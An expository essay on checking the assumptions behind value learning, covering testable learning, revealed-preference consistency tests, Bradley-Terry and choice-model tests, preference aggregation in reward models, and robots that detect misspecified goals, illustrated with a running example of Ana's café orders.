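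Their algorithm takes a candidate halfspace from any suitable learner and tries to certify that no rival does noticeably better. A rival can only gain on examples where it disagrees with the candidate, so the algorithm must bound the gain on those examples for every possible rival. It cuts the data into thin strips parallel to the candidate's boundary and compares moments within each strip, which covers all the rivals at once and avoids the exponential time needed to try them one by one. If the maximum error rate stays a fixed distance below one half, the running time is polynomial in the number of features and $1/\epsilon$. A pass remains trustworthy even if the labels break the noise assumption completely.

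Random labels are much harder to certify. Learning from them is trivial, since every rule is wrong half the time. But a sound check that accepts them must also rule out any hidden pattern that a halfspace could exploit. Goel and colleagues show that this takes more than polynomial time under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their result is about halfspaces, but by analogy, it may be harder to certify that a person has no preference between two kinds of option than to certify a clear preference.

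Goel and colleagues required the boundary to pass through the origin. Diakonikolas and colleagues removed this restriction. Their algorithm's running time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Checking also takes more computation as labels get closer to random. If $\eta$ is the maximum error rate, the exponent in their bound grows roughly as $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, which is 1.6 when labels are wrong at most 10% of the time and 25 when they may be wrong 40% of the time. They give evidence that efficient testable learners can't avoid this kind of growth, though learners that skip the check can.

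### New menus and new bidders

Another of Ana's seven preconditions was that future menus resemble past ones. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) treats a general version of this problem. The learner receives labelled examples from an old setting and unlabelled examples from a new one. For Ana, the labelled examples could be her past orders, and the unlabelled ones could be menus from cafés near her new office, where she hasn't ordered yet. The learner either rejects the new setting or returns a rule with a guarantee on its error there. It must not reject if the examples in both settings follow the same distribution.

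The guarantee is limited by $\lambda$, the smallest sum of old error and new error that any single rule in the class achieves. No learner of this kind can guarantee an error much better than a constant multiple of $\lambda$. If Ana's tastes change when she moves office, no single rule fits both her old orders and her new ones, so $\lambda$ is large, and the learner can't detect this from the menus alone.

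A check that rejects any difference would also be of little use, since no two months of menus are identical. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* allowed its algorithms to reject after even a tiny shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) strengthened completeness by requiring the learner to accept whenever the shift is below a chosen size. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extended the guarantees to neural networks and to rules that predict a number instead of a yes or no, which are closer in form to reward models.

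An assistant might prefer to refuse one unfamiliar dish rather than a whole café. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved that refusing single examples and rejecting whole settings are equivalent abilities when the learner assumes nothing about either the old setting or the new one. A learner that rejects a whole setting has detected some difference between old and new examples, and their method amplifies that weak signal into a rule that flags individual examples. Refusing single examples was already known to be computationally hard, even for halfspaces, so the equivalence implies that rejecting whole settings is hard too. Assumptions about the old setting can make the problem tractable. Tractability is also possible if the learner can ask for labels on examples of its own choice before it sees the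 new setting, which for an assistant would mean asking Ana about dishes she has never ordered.

Auction design is the closest in subject to value learning, because its assumptions are about what people would pay. A seller who wants the most revenue usually relies on theorems that require the distribution of bidders' valuations to be regular. A distribution is usually defined as regular if $v - (1-F(v))/f(v)$ never falls as $v$ rises, where $F(v)$ is the share of bidders with valuations up to $v$ and $f(v)$ is the density at $v$. Kher and Zampetakis (2025), in *Safely Learning Optimal Auctions*, proved that Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's framework cannot test regularity, so they weakened the guarantee. In their version, the seller either earns high revenue compared with the best achievable on any regular distribution close to the real one, or learns that the valuations are not regular. They also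 built a test of whether a dataset supports the Bulow-Klemperer theorem, which describes when one more bidder is worth more to a seller than a better-designed auction.

A pass here protects the seller's revenue but doesn't show that anyone has learned the bidders' values correctly. Suppose the seller treats each bid as the bidder's valuation, but every bidder offers half of what the item is worth to them. Halving regular valuations gives regular bids, so a test of regularity can't detect the error. This follows from the definition of regularity and isn't a finding of Kher and Zampetakis.

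### The price of checking

Researchers have begun to apply the same idea to algorithms that don't learn. In *Testable Testing*, Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) study programs that decide whether data fit a given kind of rule, which can save someone from training a learner that is bound to fail. Their programs may accept, reject or abstain. If they accept or reject, the answer must be right with high probability on any source of data. They may abstain only if the source breaks the assumption, a requirement that Chen and colleagues call assertiveness. Like completeness in a tester-learner pair, assertiveness limits false alarms.

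Depending on the type of rule, checking the assumption can require anywhere from no extra data to exponentially more. For conjunctions, such as "vegetarian and hot and under £10", the number of random examples needed grows as $\log n$ with or without the option to abstain. A program that made no assumption would need about $n$. For monotone rules, where adding a feature can never turn a yes into a no, a program that relies on the assumption needs about $\sqrt n$ labels, while one that must detect when the assumption fails needs a number exponential in $n^{1/4}$.

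*Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) shows that halfspaces fall in between. If the program can request a label for any point, it needs about $n^{2/3}$ labels, compared with about $n$ when it assumes nothing. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 labels instead of a million when $n$ is a million. A program that makes the Gaussian assumption without checking it needs only a fixed number of labels, whatever $n$ is.

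Chen and colleagues would like to see "testable algorithms" of this sort in many fields. The only uses they list outside learning theory are testing the quality of labels and counting triangles in networks.

*Relatively Smart* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) shows that a learner may perform well without anyone being able to certify it, however much computation is available. Suppose all but 100 of 10,000 items have the same label, and a learner sees one random item's label and predicts it for everything. If the items arrive with equal frequency, the learner will be wrong about 2% of the time on average. If the 100 exceptions arrive far more often than the rest, its error could be much higher. Ruling this out takes on the order of 100 unlabelled examples, to check that the items arrive evenly. With fewer, the learner may still be accurate, but nobody can show it. In general, a guarantee can be certified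 only if the data would look different when the guarantee was false.

### What a pass is worth

A passed check can make it less likely that a value learning procedure's preconditions are false without ruling it out. As an invented example, suppose the preconditions fail in 20% of cases, and the check catches 70% of those failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of the cases where the preconditions hold. Out of 1,000 cases, the preconditions fail in 200, of which the check catches 140 and passes 60. They hold in the other 800, of which the check stops 40 and passes 760. Of the 820 cases that pass, 60 have a false precondition, which is 7.3%, down from 20% among all cases.

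In general, if preconditions fail with probability $p$, the check catches a share $c$ of failures, and the false alarm rate is $a$, then

$$\Pr[\text{failure} \mid \text{pass}] = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1-a)}$$

The table varies the catch rate and keeps the other figures fixed.

| Share of failures caught | Chance of a failed precondition after a pass |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11.6% |
| 70% | 7.3% |
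| 90% | 2.6% |
| 95% | 1.3% |
| 99% | 0.3% |

To bring the risk below 1%, the check has to catch just over 96% of failures. The risk also depends heavily on how often preconditions fail, which a designer may not know. If the check catches 70% of failures, the chance that preconditions have failed despite a pass is 1.6% when they fail in 5% of cases and 24% when they fail in half.

These are chances that a precondition is false, and some of those failures will be harmless, like Ana's habit on one day in ten. Soundness directly limits the harmful ones. If a check is sound with $\delta$ at 1%, a bad output gets through in at most 1% of cases, whatever the mixture of cases. When 82% of cases pass, at most 1.2% of the passes can be bad. But if conditions are so poor that only 2% of cases pass, up to half of the passes could be bad.

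A second check gives no protection against failures that both checks miss, as with Yudkowsky's two definitions of "want". If two checks each catch 70% of failures and their misses are independent, passing both brings the risk of failure down to 2.4%. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan can rely on repetition because their definition requires the tester to raise the alarm more than three-quarters of the time on every source of data where the learner fails too often.

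### Predicting Ana's choices and recovering her values

The theory of testable learning is about predicting labels. The comparison below extends it to human values by inference from the definitions, and none of the papers on classifiers makes this comparison.

In the soundness condition, $y$ is a label the learner can observe, which for Ana is what she ordered. On the café's fixed menu, a rule that always predicts soup is wrong on 24% of days, and no other rule does better. The rule therefore meets the standard exactly, and a sound check may pass it. If the menus follow the assumed distribution, a complete check must pass it with high probability. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester would not use her orders at all. But Ana values noodles most, so the certified rule is wrong about her values every day.

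A check on the noise in Ana's orders can pass even when its assumption is false. Ana ordered soup 76 times and noodles 18 times. If she prefers noodles, 81% of those 94 orders contradict her preference, which violates the Massart condition. If she prefers soup, only 19% do, and the condition holds. Either preference fits the record. A complete check must accept any record that could arise when the assumption holds, so it will accept this one, with soup as her favourite.

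The missing piece can be stated exactly. Let $h$ be the dish the rule picks, $y$ the dish Ana orders and $v$ the dish she values most. Whenever $h$ differs from $v$, either $h$ differs from $y$ or $y$ differs from $v$, so

$$\Pr[h \neq v] \le \Pr[h \neq y] + \Pr[y \neq v]$$

Testable learning can limit the first term on the right. A limit on the second term, which is how often Ana orders something other than what she values most, has to come from another source. If someone could show that the second term was at most 5%, a certified prediction error of 6% would guarantee that the rule was wrong about her values at most 11% of the time. On the fixed menu, the two terms are 24% and 82%, which add up to more than 100%, so they give no guarantee.

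A small second term is sufficient but not necessary. With a shuffled menu, the assistant ranks noodles first even though Ana orders something else on 59% of days. That ranking depends on her mistakes not favouring any one dish, which is also a claim about how her orders relate to her values, and the orders alone don't establish it.

The theory of distribution shift is the closest formal match because it allows for labels that the learner never sees. Here, Ana's orders are the old labels and her true favourites are the new ones. A rule that always picks noodles gets 82% of her orders wrong and none of her favourites, while one that always picks soup gets 24% of her orders wrong and all of her favourites. The smaller of the two total error rates, 0.82, corresponds to $\lambda$. It is far too large for a useful guarantee, and nobody could calculate it without already knowing what Ana values.

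Dughmi and Pour's condition for certification leads to the same conclusion. On the fixed menu, Ana and a colleague who actually loves soup could leave identical records. Any certificate valid for both must allow for the possibility that soup is the wrong choice every day. Shuffling the menu would distinguish these two, but some people value different things and still make the same choices on every menu.

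## Testing whether choices fit the assumed kind of preference

An assistant can check whether any stable values could explain Ana's orders before it works out which ones do. The designer runs this check once, on a fixed record of choices, before the system acts on anything it has learned. Economists built the first such checks for shoppers' choices, in a field called revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson started in 1938. Statisticians have since built others for pairwise comparisons, the data used to train reward models.

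### Two shopping trips that no preference explains

Suppose a shopper buys only coffee and tea. On her first trip, a packet of coffee costs 2 and a packet of tea costs 1, and she buys four packets of coffee and two of tea. On her second trip, the prices are swapped, and she buys two packets of coffee and four of tea.

| | Cost of 4 coffee, 2 tea | Cost of 2 coffee, 4 tea |
|---|---|---|
| First trip, prices 2 and 1 | 10 (bought) | 8 |
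| Second trip, prices 1 and 2 | 8 | 10 (bought) |

On the first trip she bought the coffee basket, though she could have bought the tea basket and had 2 left over for more of either drink. If she prefers more to less, she must like the coffee basket better. By the same reasoning, the second trip shows that she likes the tea basket better, so no stable preference fits both trips.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions like this one, including those that involve a chain of purchases. If she chose basket A when she could afford B, and B when she could afford C, she must never choose C when A costs less than C.

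Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP, there is a utility function (a rule that scores every basket) that rises with the quantities and makes each purchase the best one the shopper could afford. If the record violates GARP, no such function exists. A shopper who has stable preferences and never makes mistakes therefore can't fail the test, and once a record has passed, no other test of the same prices and purchases could refute stable preferences. But the theorem shows only that at least one utility function fits, and usually many do.

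Real shoppers slip, so Afriat also proposed a measure of how badly a record fails, the critical cost efficiency index. It treats basket $x_j$ as affordable on trip $i$ only if it cost no more than a fraction $e$ of what the shopper spent:

$$e \,(p_i \cdot x_i) \ge p_i \cdot x_j$$

Here $p_i$ stands for the prices on trip $i$ and $x_i$ for the basket she bought. The index is the largest $e$ between 0 and 1 at which the record passes. For the coffee and tea shopper it is 0.8. If her budgets shrink from 10 to 8, she can only just afford the other basket on each trip, and she might like the two equally. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the index as a measure of overspending. If she likes the baskets equally, she could have bought an equally good one for 8 on either trip, so she wasted 20% of her money.

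### How often random choices would pass

A test that almost everyone passes provides little evidence. Suppose someone spends 10 on each of the same two trips but picks a point on the budget line at random, with fractions of a packet allowed. She violates GARP only if she buys more than three and a third packets of the more expensive drink on both trips. On each trip, the chance of buying that much is one in three, so she violates GARP one time in nine and passes 89% of the time. Statisticians call a test's chance of catching a failure its power, and a test based on two trips has very little.

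More choices from more varied budgets give the test more power. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) gave 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel 25 budget lines each. On every line, participants divided points between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pay out only one and that each was equally likely to be chosen. At the end, the computer chose one round at random and paid €0.25 per point. When Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people who chose at random on such lines, all of them violated GARP.

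The real participants had a mean efficiency index of 0.881, against 0.659 for the random choosers. More than half scored above 0.925, a level that only about 5% of the random choosers reached. Most people's choices were therefore far more consistent than random ones, though only 22.8% of people had no violations. An index one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19% more household wealth. An earlier laboratory study of 93 students and staff at Berkeley, with 50 budget lines each, found a mean index of 0.954.

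No natural threshold separates acceptable records from bad ones. The economist Hal Varian suggested 0.95, which 45% of the Dutch participants exceeded. A value learner that used his threshold would reject the records of more than half of them, and one that required a perfect score would reject more than three-quarters. The index also depends on the worst contradiction in the record, so one large contradiction can lower it more than many small ones.

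GARP has another drawback for a learner that uses the exponential model, because someone who follows that model exactly will still make occasional mistakes and so will sometimes violate GARP. To test the model, the learner has to look at how often people choose each option, which requires repeated choices.

### Odds that have to multiply

With only two options, the exponential model becomes the Bradley-Terry model, the usual basis for training reward models. If option $a$ has the score $u(a)$ and option $b$ the score $u(b)$, the odds that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ are

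$$\frac{P(a \succ b)}{P(b \succ a)} = e^{u(a) - u(b)}$$

The odds depend only on the difference between the scores, so the odds along a chain of comparisons multiply. If Ana prefers noodles to soup by three to one, and soup to salad by two to one, she must prefer noodles to salad by six to one, or about 86% of the time. If she picks noodles over salad only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three rates.

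A test needs a closed loop of comparisons. If the assistant has compared noodles with soup and soup with salad, but never noodles with salad, some scores will fit whatever Ana chose. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for data that record how much better one option is than another. Suppose Ana rates noodles 2 points above soup, soup 1 point above salad, and noodles only 1 point above salad. The first two ratings imply a gap of 3 between noodles and salad, so even the best-fitting scores miss each rating by two-thirds of a point. The paper's tests add up the squares of such misses. The sum is always zero when the compared pairs form no loop, and the tests also have no power to detect an inconsistency if the data leave out the comparisons that would show it.

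Testing for loops in preferences has a serious limit for reward models, because many datasets contain only two answers to each prompt, and a single comparison can't form a loop. The tests can't be run on these datasets unless someone collects a third answer and compares it with the other two.

### Four noodle dishes and one soup

For menus of more than two dishes, the exponential model makes a stronger assumption, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Adding a dish must not change the relative odds of the dishes already there. If $P_M(x)$ is the probability of choosing dish $x$ from menu $M$, then for any two menus $M$ and $N$ that both offer dishes $x$ and $y$,

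$$\frac{P_M(x)}{P_M(y)} = \frac{P_N(x)}{P_N(y)}$$

The condition is equivalent to the exponential model: people satisfy it exactly when some set of scores describes their choices on every menu.

The exponential model tends to fail when some options are near-duplicates. Suppose Ana picks noodles over soup 75% of the time, and the café then offers four noodle dishes that she regards as the same. She still wants noodles 75% of the time, so each noodle dish gets about 19% of her orders and soup gets 25%. An assistant that fits the exponential model to these orders ranks soup above every noodle dish. If the café later drops three of the noodle dishes, the assistant will order soup for Ana, even though she would pick noodles 75% of the time.

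No test that uses only pairwise choices can detect this failure. Ana picks any noodle dish over soup 75% of the time and splits evenly between any two noodle dishes, which fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. The failure appears only on larger menus. When she can choose soup or either of two noodle dishes, the model predicts that she orders soup one time in seven, but she actually orders it one time in four. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this point for a model in which a person's liking for similar options can rise and fall together. Pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to learn these correlations, but people's choices of the best of three options do.

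### The number of choices a test needs

A designer who suspects that the noodle dishes are causing a problem can test for it with little effort. Suppose the assistant knows that Ana prefers noodles to soup by three to one. It offers her soup and two noodle dishes on 100 days and raises an alarm if she orders soup 21 times or more. The alarm will go off 85% of the time for Ana, who doesn't fit the model, and about 4% of the time for someone who does.

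Testing for every possible violation requires far more choices. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, calculated a minimum number of choices that any reliable test would need in the worst case. If a violation may occur on any menu that the café could assemble from $n$ dishes, this minimum grows exponentially with $n$, so going from 20 dishes to 40 raises it roughly a thousandfold. It grows this quickly because people can violate the condition in a separate way on every menu, while there are relatively few ways to satisfy it.

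If only pairs matter, the minimum grows in proportion to $n$, so going from 20 dishes to 40 only doubles it. Seshadri and Ugander therefore suggest testing only the menus that matter for the task. That seems right for Ana, who will never see most of the possible menus, but passing gives no evidence about menus outside the tested set. They propose no new test and describe the older ones as unreliable. In simulations they cite, data that satisfied the condition often failed these tests even with enormous samples, while data that violated it often passed.

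For pairs, Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, did build a test. With $n$ options and $k$ comparisons of every pair, the smallest departure from the model that any test can reliably detect is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nk}}$$

Their test achieves this rate, which agrees with Seshadri and Ugander's bound for pairs. Because $n$ appears in the formula, a few comparisons per pair are enough when there are many options. Detecting departures half as large takes four times as many comparisons of each pair, which for ten dishes might mean 1,800 judgements instead of 450. However, the test measures departure across the whole table, so it can miss a large violation that affects only a few pairs.

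Choices may also fail a Bradley-Terry test only because the formula has the wrong shape. People might have a stable score for every option but make errors that follow a bell curve instead of the exponential rule. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) extends the method to a wide family of such models, though the designer must still specify which one to test. It also proves limits on the test's errors that hold however often someone looks at the results as data arrive. Without such limits, a designer who checks every day and stops at the first convenient answer can make almost any test misleading.

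### Making the data prove consistency

Most of these tests treat the model as right unless the data strongly contradict it. This limits false alarms to a chosen rate, often 5%, but doesn't limit missed failures. With only three dishes and three comparisons of each pair, hardly any record could fail, so a pass would be almost no evidence for the model. In the terms of learning theory, these tests are designed for completeness, and their soundness depends on the amount of data.

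Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, reversed the presumption with a test that assumes a person's preferences are inconsistent until the data show otherwise. The test checks a weaker condition than Bradley-Terry. It requires that if Ana picks noodles over soup at least half the time, and soup over salad at least half the time, she also picks noodles over salad at least half the time. Someone who violates the condition passes at most about 5% of the time, provided the assistant has enough comparisons of each pair.

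The drawback is that consistent people need a lot of data to pass. Suppose Ana chooses noodles over soup, soup over salad and noodles over salad, each 60% of the time. Toyoda's formula requires about 105 comparisons of each pair before she passes. If she made each of those choices 80% of the time, about 11 would be enough. The test needs more comparisons when preferences are nearly even, so a learner that treated the lack of a pass as a warning would stop for many people whose preferences are consistent but weak.

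Toyoda ran the test only on simulated data, with 3, 10 and 15 options. In the hardest case for his test, the rate of wrong passes stayed close to 5%. A rival method, which assumes that no two options are evenly matched, had a rate far above 5% when two pairs were even. His version requires the same number of comparisons for every pair, which few reward-model datasets could provide. Because it tests only the direction of preferences, a pass supports a ranking but not the scores that the Bradley-Terry model would assign.

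### Consistent people, inconsistent totals

Developers usually train a reward model on the pooled judgements of many raters, and pooling can create contradictions that no single rater has. Suppose three raters rank three answers from best to worst, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent people's preferences only if there is no such cycle. Under mild assumptions, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of candidate answers grows. An inconsistency in pooled data therefore doesn't show whether individual raters are inconsistent or just disagree with each other.

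Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give a general account of this problem in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's data, such as who the rater is, what instructions they had, or how carefully they read the answers. Ana's busy days are also hidden context, because her assistant sees her orders but not her diary.

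Ordinary Bradley-Terry training provably resolves differences between raters' preferences by a voting rule called Borda count. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the option that wins the largest share of its comparisons gets the highest score. Suppose an assistant chooses one lunch for an office of 100 people. Sixty rank noodles first, soup second and salad last, while 40 rank soup first, salad second and noodles last. Soup gets the highest score because it wins 70% of its comparisons and noodles win 60%, even though most of the office prefers noodles.

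| | Against noodles | Against soup | Against salad | Average share won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noodles | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Soup | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Salad | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The trained model ranks soup first, although most people prefer noodles to soup. Noodles would have won if salad had not been on the menu. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduced this effect by training on synthetic preferences. With two options, the trained model almost always chose the one the majority preferred, but with a third option in the data, it almost always chose the other of the original two. Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the 60 noodle lovers claimed to prefer salad to soup, soup's average would fall to 40% and noodles would win.

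A different voting rule would not solve the whole problem, because comparisons don't record how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions, and most of them would rather not read about a grant for low-income families. If four in five users each lose 1 unit from seeing the information and each of the others gains 10, the average gain is 1.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving the information out. If each of the others gained only 2 units, there would be an average loss of 0.4, but the comparisons would be identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this prevents any method from always recovering the ranking by average benefit from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

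### A distribution of scores instead of one

Hidden context can still leave detectable traces. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single number. One version learns a mean and a variance for each answer, while the categorical version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. If raters agree about some answers and split over others, the model can fit the data better by giving the disputed answers a wider spread of scores.

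To summarise a dataset, they calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between answers:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the mean scores}}{\text{variance of the mean scores} + \text{average variance within an answer}}$$

A value near 1 means that the answers themselves explain almost all the variation. A low value points to something missing from the data.

The researchers tested this on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had judged half the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers combined the halves and left out which instruction applied, which created hidden context of a known kind. They also collected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and measured how often an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

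| Training data | $r^2$, mean and variance | $r^2$, categorical | Harmful answer preferred by ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 | 3.7% |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 | 25.1% |

Both versions had their lowest $r^2$ on the combined data, so the measure detected the missing instruction even though the model was never told about it. The spread also helped in choosing answers. When the researchers scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution, which penalises disputed answers, the categorical model preferred the harmful answer for 13.4% of the jailbreak prompts. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Scoring by the bottom 1% was essential, because with average scores the same model preferred the harmful answer for 32.1% of the prompts, which is worse than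 the ordinary model.

Nobody knows what value of $r^2$ should trigger a warning, and the efficiency index has the same weakness. A value of 0.53 occurred with mixed instructions in one version of the model and with a single instruction in the other. The researchers could interpret their figures because they had the two halves of the data to compare, but a designer facing an unknown problem would not have them. A low value also doesn't identify the cause, since careless raters widen the spread just as disagreement does.

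The method also treats the scores of the two answers in a comparison as independent, although the same rater, with the same hidden context, judges both. It can therefore learn that people disagree about two answers without learning whether the people who like one also like the other. The 2025 result of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues suggests that better training on pairs would not fix this, and that designers should instead ask raters to choose among three answers.

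### Consistent mistakes and good reasons to change

Every test in this family checks for contradictions between choices, so it cannot detect a mistake that someone makes consistently. Choi and colleagues describe a participant who puts all the points into the same account in every round. This participant's efficiency index is a perfect 1, because someone who cared only about that account would choose the same way. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so whenever the favoured account was the more expensive one, the participant could have had more points at the same odds by choosing the other. About 2.5% of the participants behaved almost exactly like this.

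To catch such mistakes, Choi and colleagues also assumed that a sensible person should make the same choice if the labels were swapped, since the accounts were interchangeable. They combined each person's record with a mirror image in which the accounts had changed places, and the mean index fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Shuffling Ana's menu works for the same reason. Both checks rely on a judgement about what should make no difference, and we can't infer that judgement from the choices themselves.

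Whether Ana's habit is detected depends on the test. Suppose the café offers her two dishes at a time, always listing soup before noodles and noodles before salad, and she still taps the top dish on seven days in ten. She will choose soup over noodles 77.5% of the time, noodles over salad 92.5% and soup over salad 85%. These preferences are consistent in direction, so she passes Toyoda's test with soup in first place. She could fail a Bradley-Terry test, because the first two figures imply that she should choose soup over salad about 98% of the time. Detecting this mismatch reliably would take roughly 55 comparisons of each pair. But if she were busy every day and always tapped the top dish, she would pass both tests, even though her habit would be worse.

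Designers can also improve the fit by changing how raters judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which teaching people a particular model of how to compare options moved their stated preferences towards it. This may help if the model describes how people would want to judge after some thought. Otherwise it makes a false assumption harder to detect, since the raters now behave as the model predicts.

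People can also fail the test for good reasons. The shopper with an index of 0.8 may have switched from coffee to tea because her doctor told her, between the two trips, to cut down on caffeine. Each basket was right for her when she bought it, but the index still counts the change as a 20% waste of money. Choi and colleagues note that choices may violate GARP when something outside the record, such as the person's point of comparison, changes between choices.

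A learner could allow for changes in preferences by testing each period separately. But splitting the record leaves fewer choices in each part to contradict one another, so the test loses power. If the learner assumes the shopper's preferences can change between any two trips, each period contains a single purchase, and every possible record passes.

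## Learners that measure how badly they fit

A system needs a check that keeps running while it learns and acts. A test on a finished record of choices can't catch problems that arise later, when people give the system new instructions or its actions take it into unfamiliar situations. Researchers have built running checks for robots that people correct by hand and for the reward models used to train chatbots. Checks for concepts that stop making sense in new situations are less developed.

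### When no goal explains the correction

Suppose a household robot carries a cup too high, and its owner pushes the arm down towards the table. If the robot can't represent distance from the table, none of the goals it considers will explain the push. Keeping a probability for each goal doesn't help, because new evidence only moves probability from one wrong goal to another.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, proposed a way for the robot to notice. They use $\beta$, the number in the exponential model that measures how reliably people pick what they value. Many learners fix $\beta$ in advance, but this robot estimates it separately for every goal it considers. If the person is pursuing one of those goals, her actions look efficient for it and $\beta$ comes out high.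 If she seems to be acting at random whichever goal the robot tries, it probably lacks the one she has in mind. The robot can raise a flag when, for every goal $\theta$, the most probable $\beta$ is below a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\arg\max_{\beta}\; b(\beta \mid \theta) < \epsilon \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

Here $b$ is the robot's belief after seeing what the person did. Choices alone don't determine $\beta$, so Bobu and colleagues fix the overall size of the weights in each goal, which lets the robot compare $\beta$ between goals.

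A low $\beta$ limits the damage even if the robot never flags a problem. At $\beta = 0$ the robot expects the same behaviour whatever her goal is, so the push gives it no evidence about her goal and its beliefs don't change.

### An ingredient the assistant doesn't represent

Suppose Ana dislikes coriander, but the assistant describes dishes only by price and spiciness. On each of 40 days she chooses between two dishes, one with coriander and one without, and always takes the one without. The coriander is equally likely to be in the cheaper or the more expensive dish, and equally likely to be in the milder or the hotter one. If the two dishes always differ by one unit on each feature, the best-fitting $\beta$ for a goal is the logarithm of the ratio of choices that agree with the goal to choices that don't, or zero if most don't. A typical record might look like this.

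| Goal the assistant considers | Choices that agree | Best-fitting $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper food | 22 of 40 | 0.20 |
| Dearer food | 18 of 40 | 0 |
| Milder food | 19 of 40 | 0 |
| Hotter food | 21 of 40 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant raises an alarm. If Ana had cared about price and taken the cheaper dish 36 times, $\beta$ for that goal would have been 2.2 and the assistant would have continued.

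The check can fail to detect by chance that the right goal is missing. A goal passes the threshold if it agrees with at least 25 of the 40 choices, and the chance that at least one of these four goals does so by accident is 28%. If the assistant considered ten unrelated features instead of two, the chance would be 81%, so a richer set of goals makes the check more likely to miss the problem. More data can make up for this. With 400 choices and ten features, an accidental pass would happen less than once in 10,000 records.

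No amount of data helps if coriander tends to appear with something the assistant does represent. Suppose the café puts coriander in the hotter dish on 36 of the 40 days. Ana then picks the milder dish 36 times, and the assistant infers, with a $\beta$ of 2.2, that she likes mild food. It will order her a mild soup full of coriander and steer her away from a hot curry without any, though she might love the curry.

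### Twelve people and a coffee cup

Bobu and colleagues found both outcomes with a real robot arm. They asked 12 people to guide the arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people had to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal with a high $\beta$ from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they had to keep it away from their own bodies, $\beta$ was low for every goal, because the robot had no feature for that distance.

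The researchers then changed the starting position so that some paths around the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot inferred from such a path, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop. Other people took a shorter path past the laptop, and their demonstrations again gave a low $\beta$. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, its confidence in the laptop goal was lower than when people really had been avoiding the laptop. The varied demonstrations therefore weakened the false explanation but didn't remove it.

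The signal can also be low when the robot represents the right feature. To measure closeness to the table, the robot's formula added up the distance at every point on the path, so the best path went straight down and then along the tabletop. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which scored worse by that formula. A single demonstration left the robot unsure what people wanted, but it inferred the right goal from all 12 together. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing goal from a wrong behavioural model, since both make people look erratic.

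Physical corrections need a faster calculation, because the robot has to respond while the person is still pushing. Bobu and colleagues compare the push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $u$ is the actual push, $u^*$ is the smallest equivalent push, $k$ is the number of dimensions in which a push can vary, and $\lambda$ sets how much the person minds effort. Suppose the robot models only the cup's height, with $k = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$. Someone pushes down with a force of 4 and sideways with a force of 1. A push of 4 straight down would have lowered the cup just as much, so the squared forces differ by 1 and $\hat\beta$ is 1. If the sideways force is 3, they differ by 9 and $\hat\beta$ falls to 0.11. A person who pushes that hard sideways is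 probably trying to change something besides the height.

The robot converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability that the push concerned a feature it knows, and scales its learning by that probability, so it learns as much as an ordinary robot at 1 and nothing at 0. To calibrate the conversion, the researchers collected pushes from another 12 people. They had told these people what to correct, so they knew which pushes concerned missing features. A designer usually won't know which features are missing.

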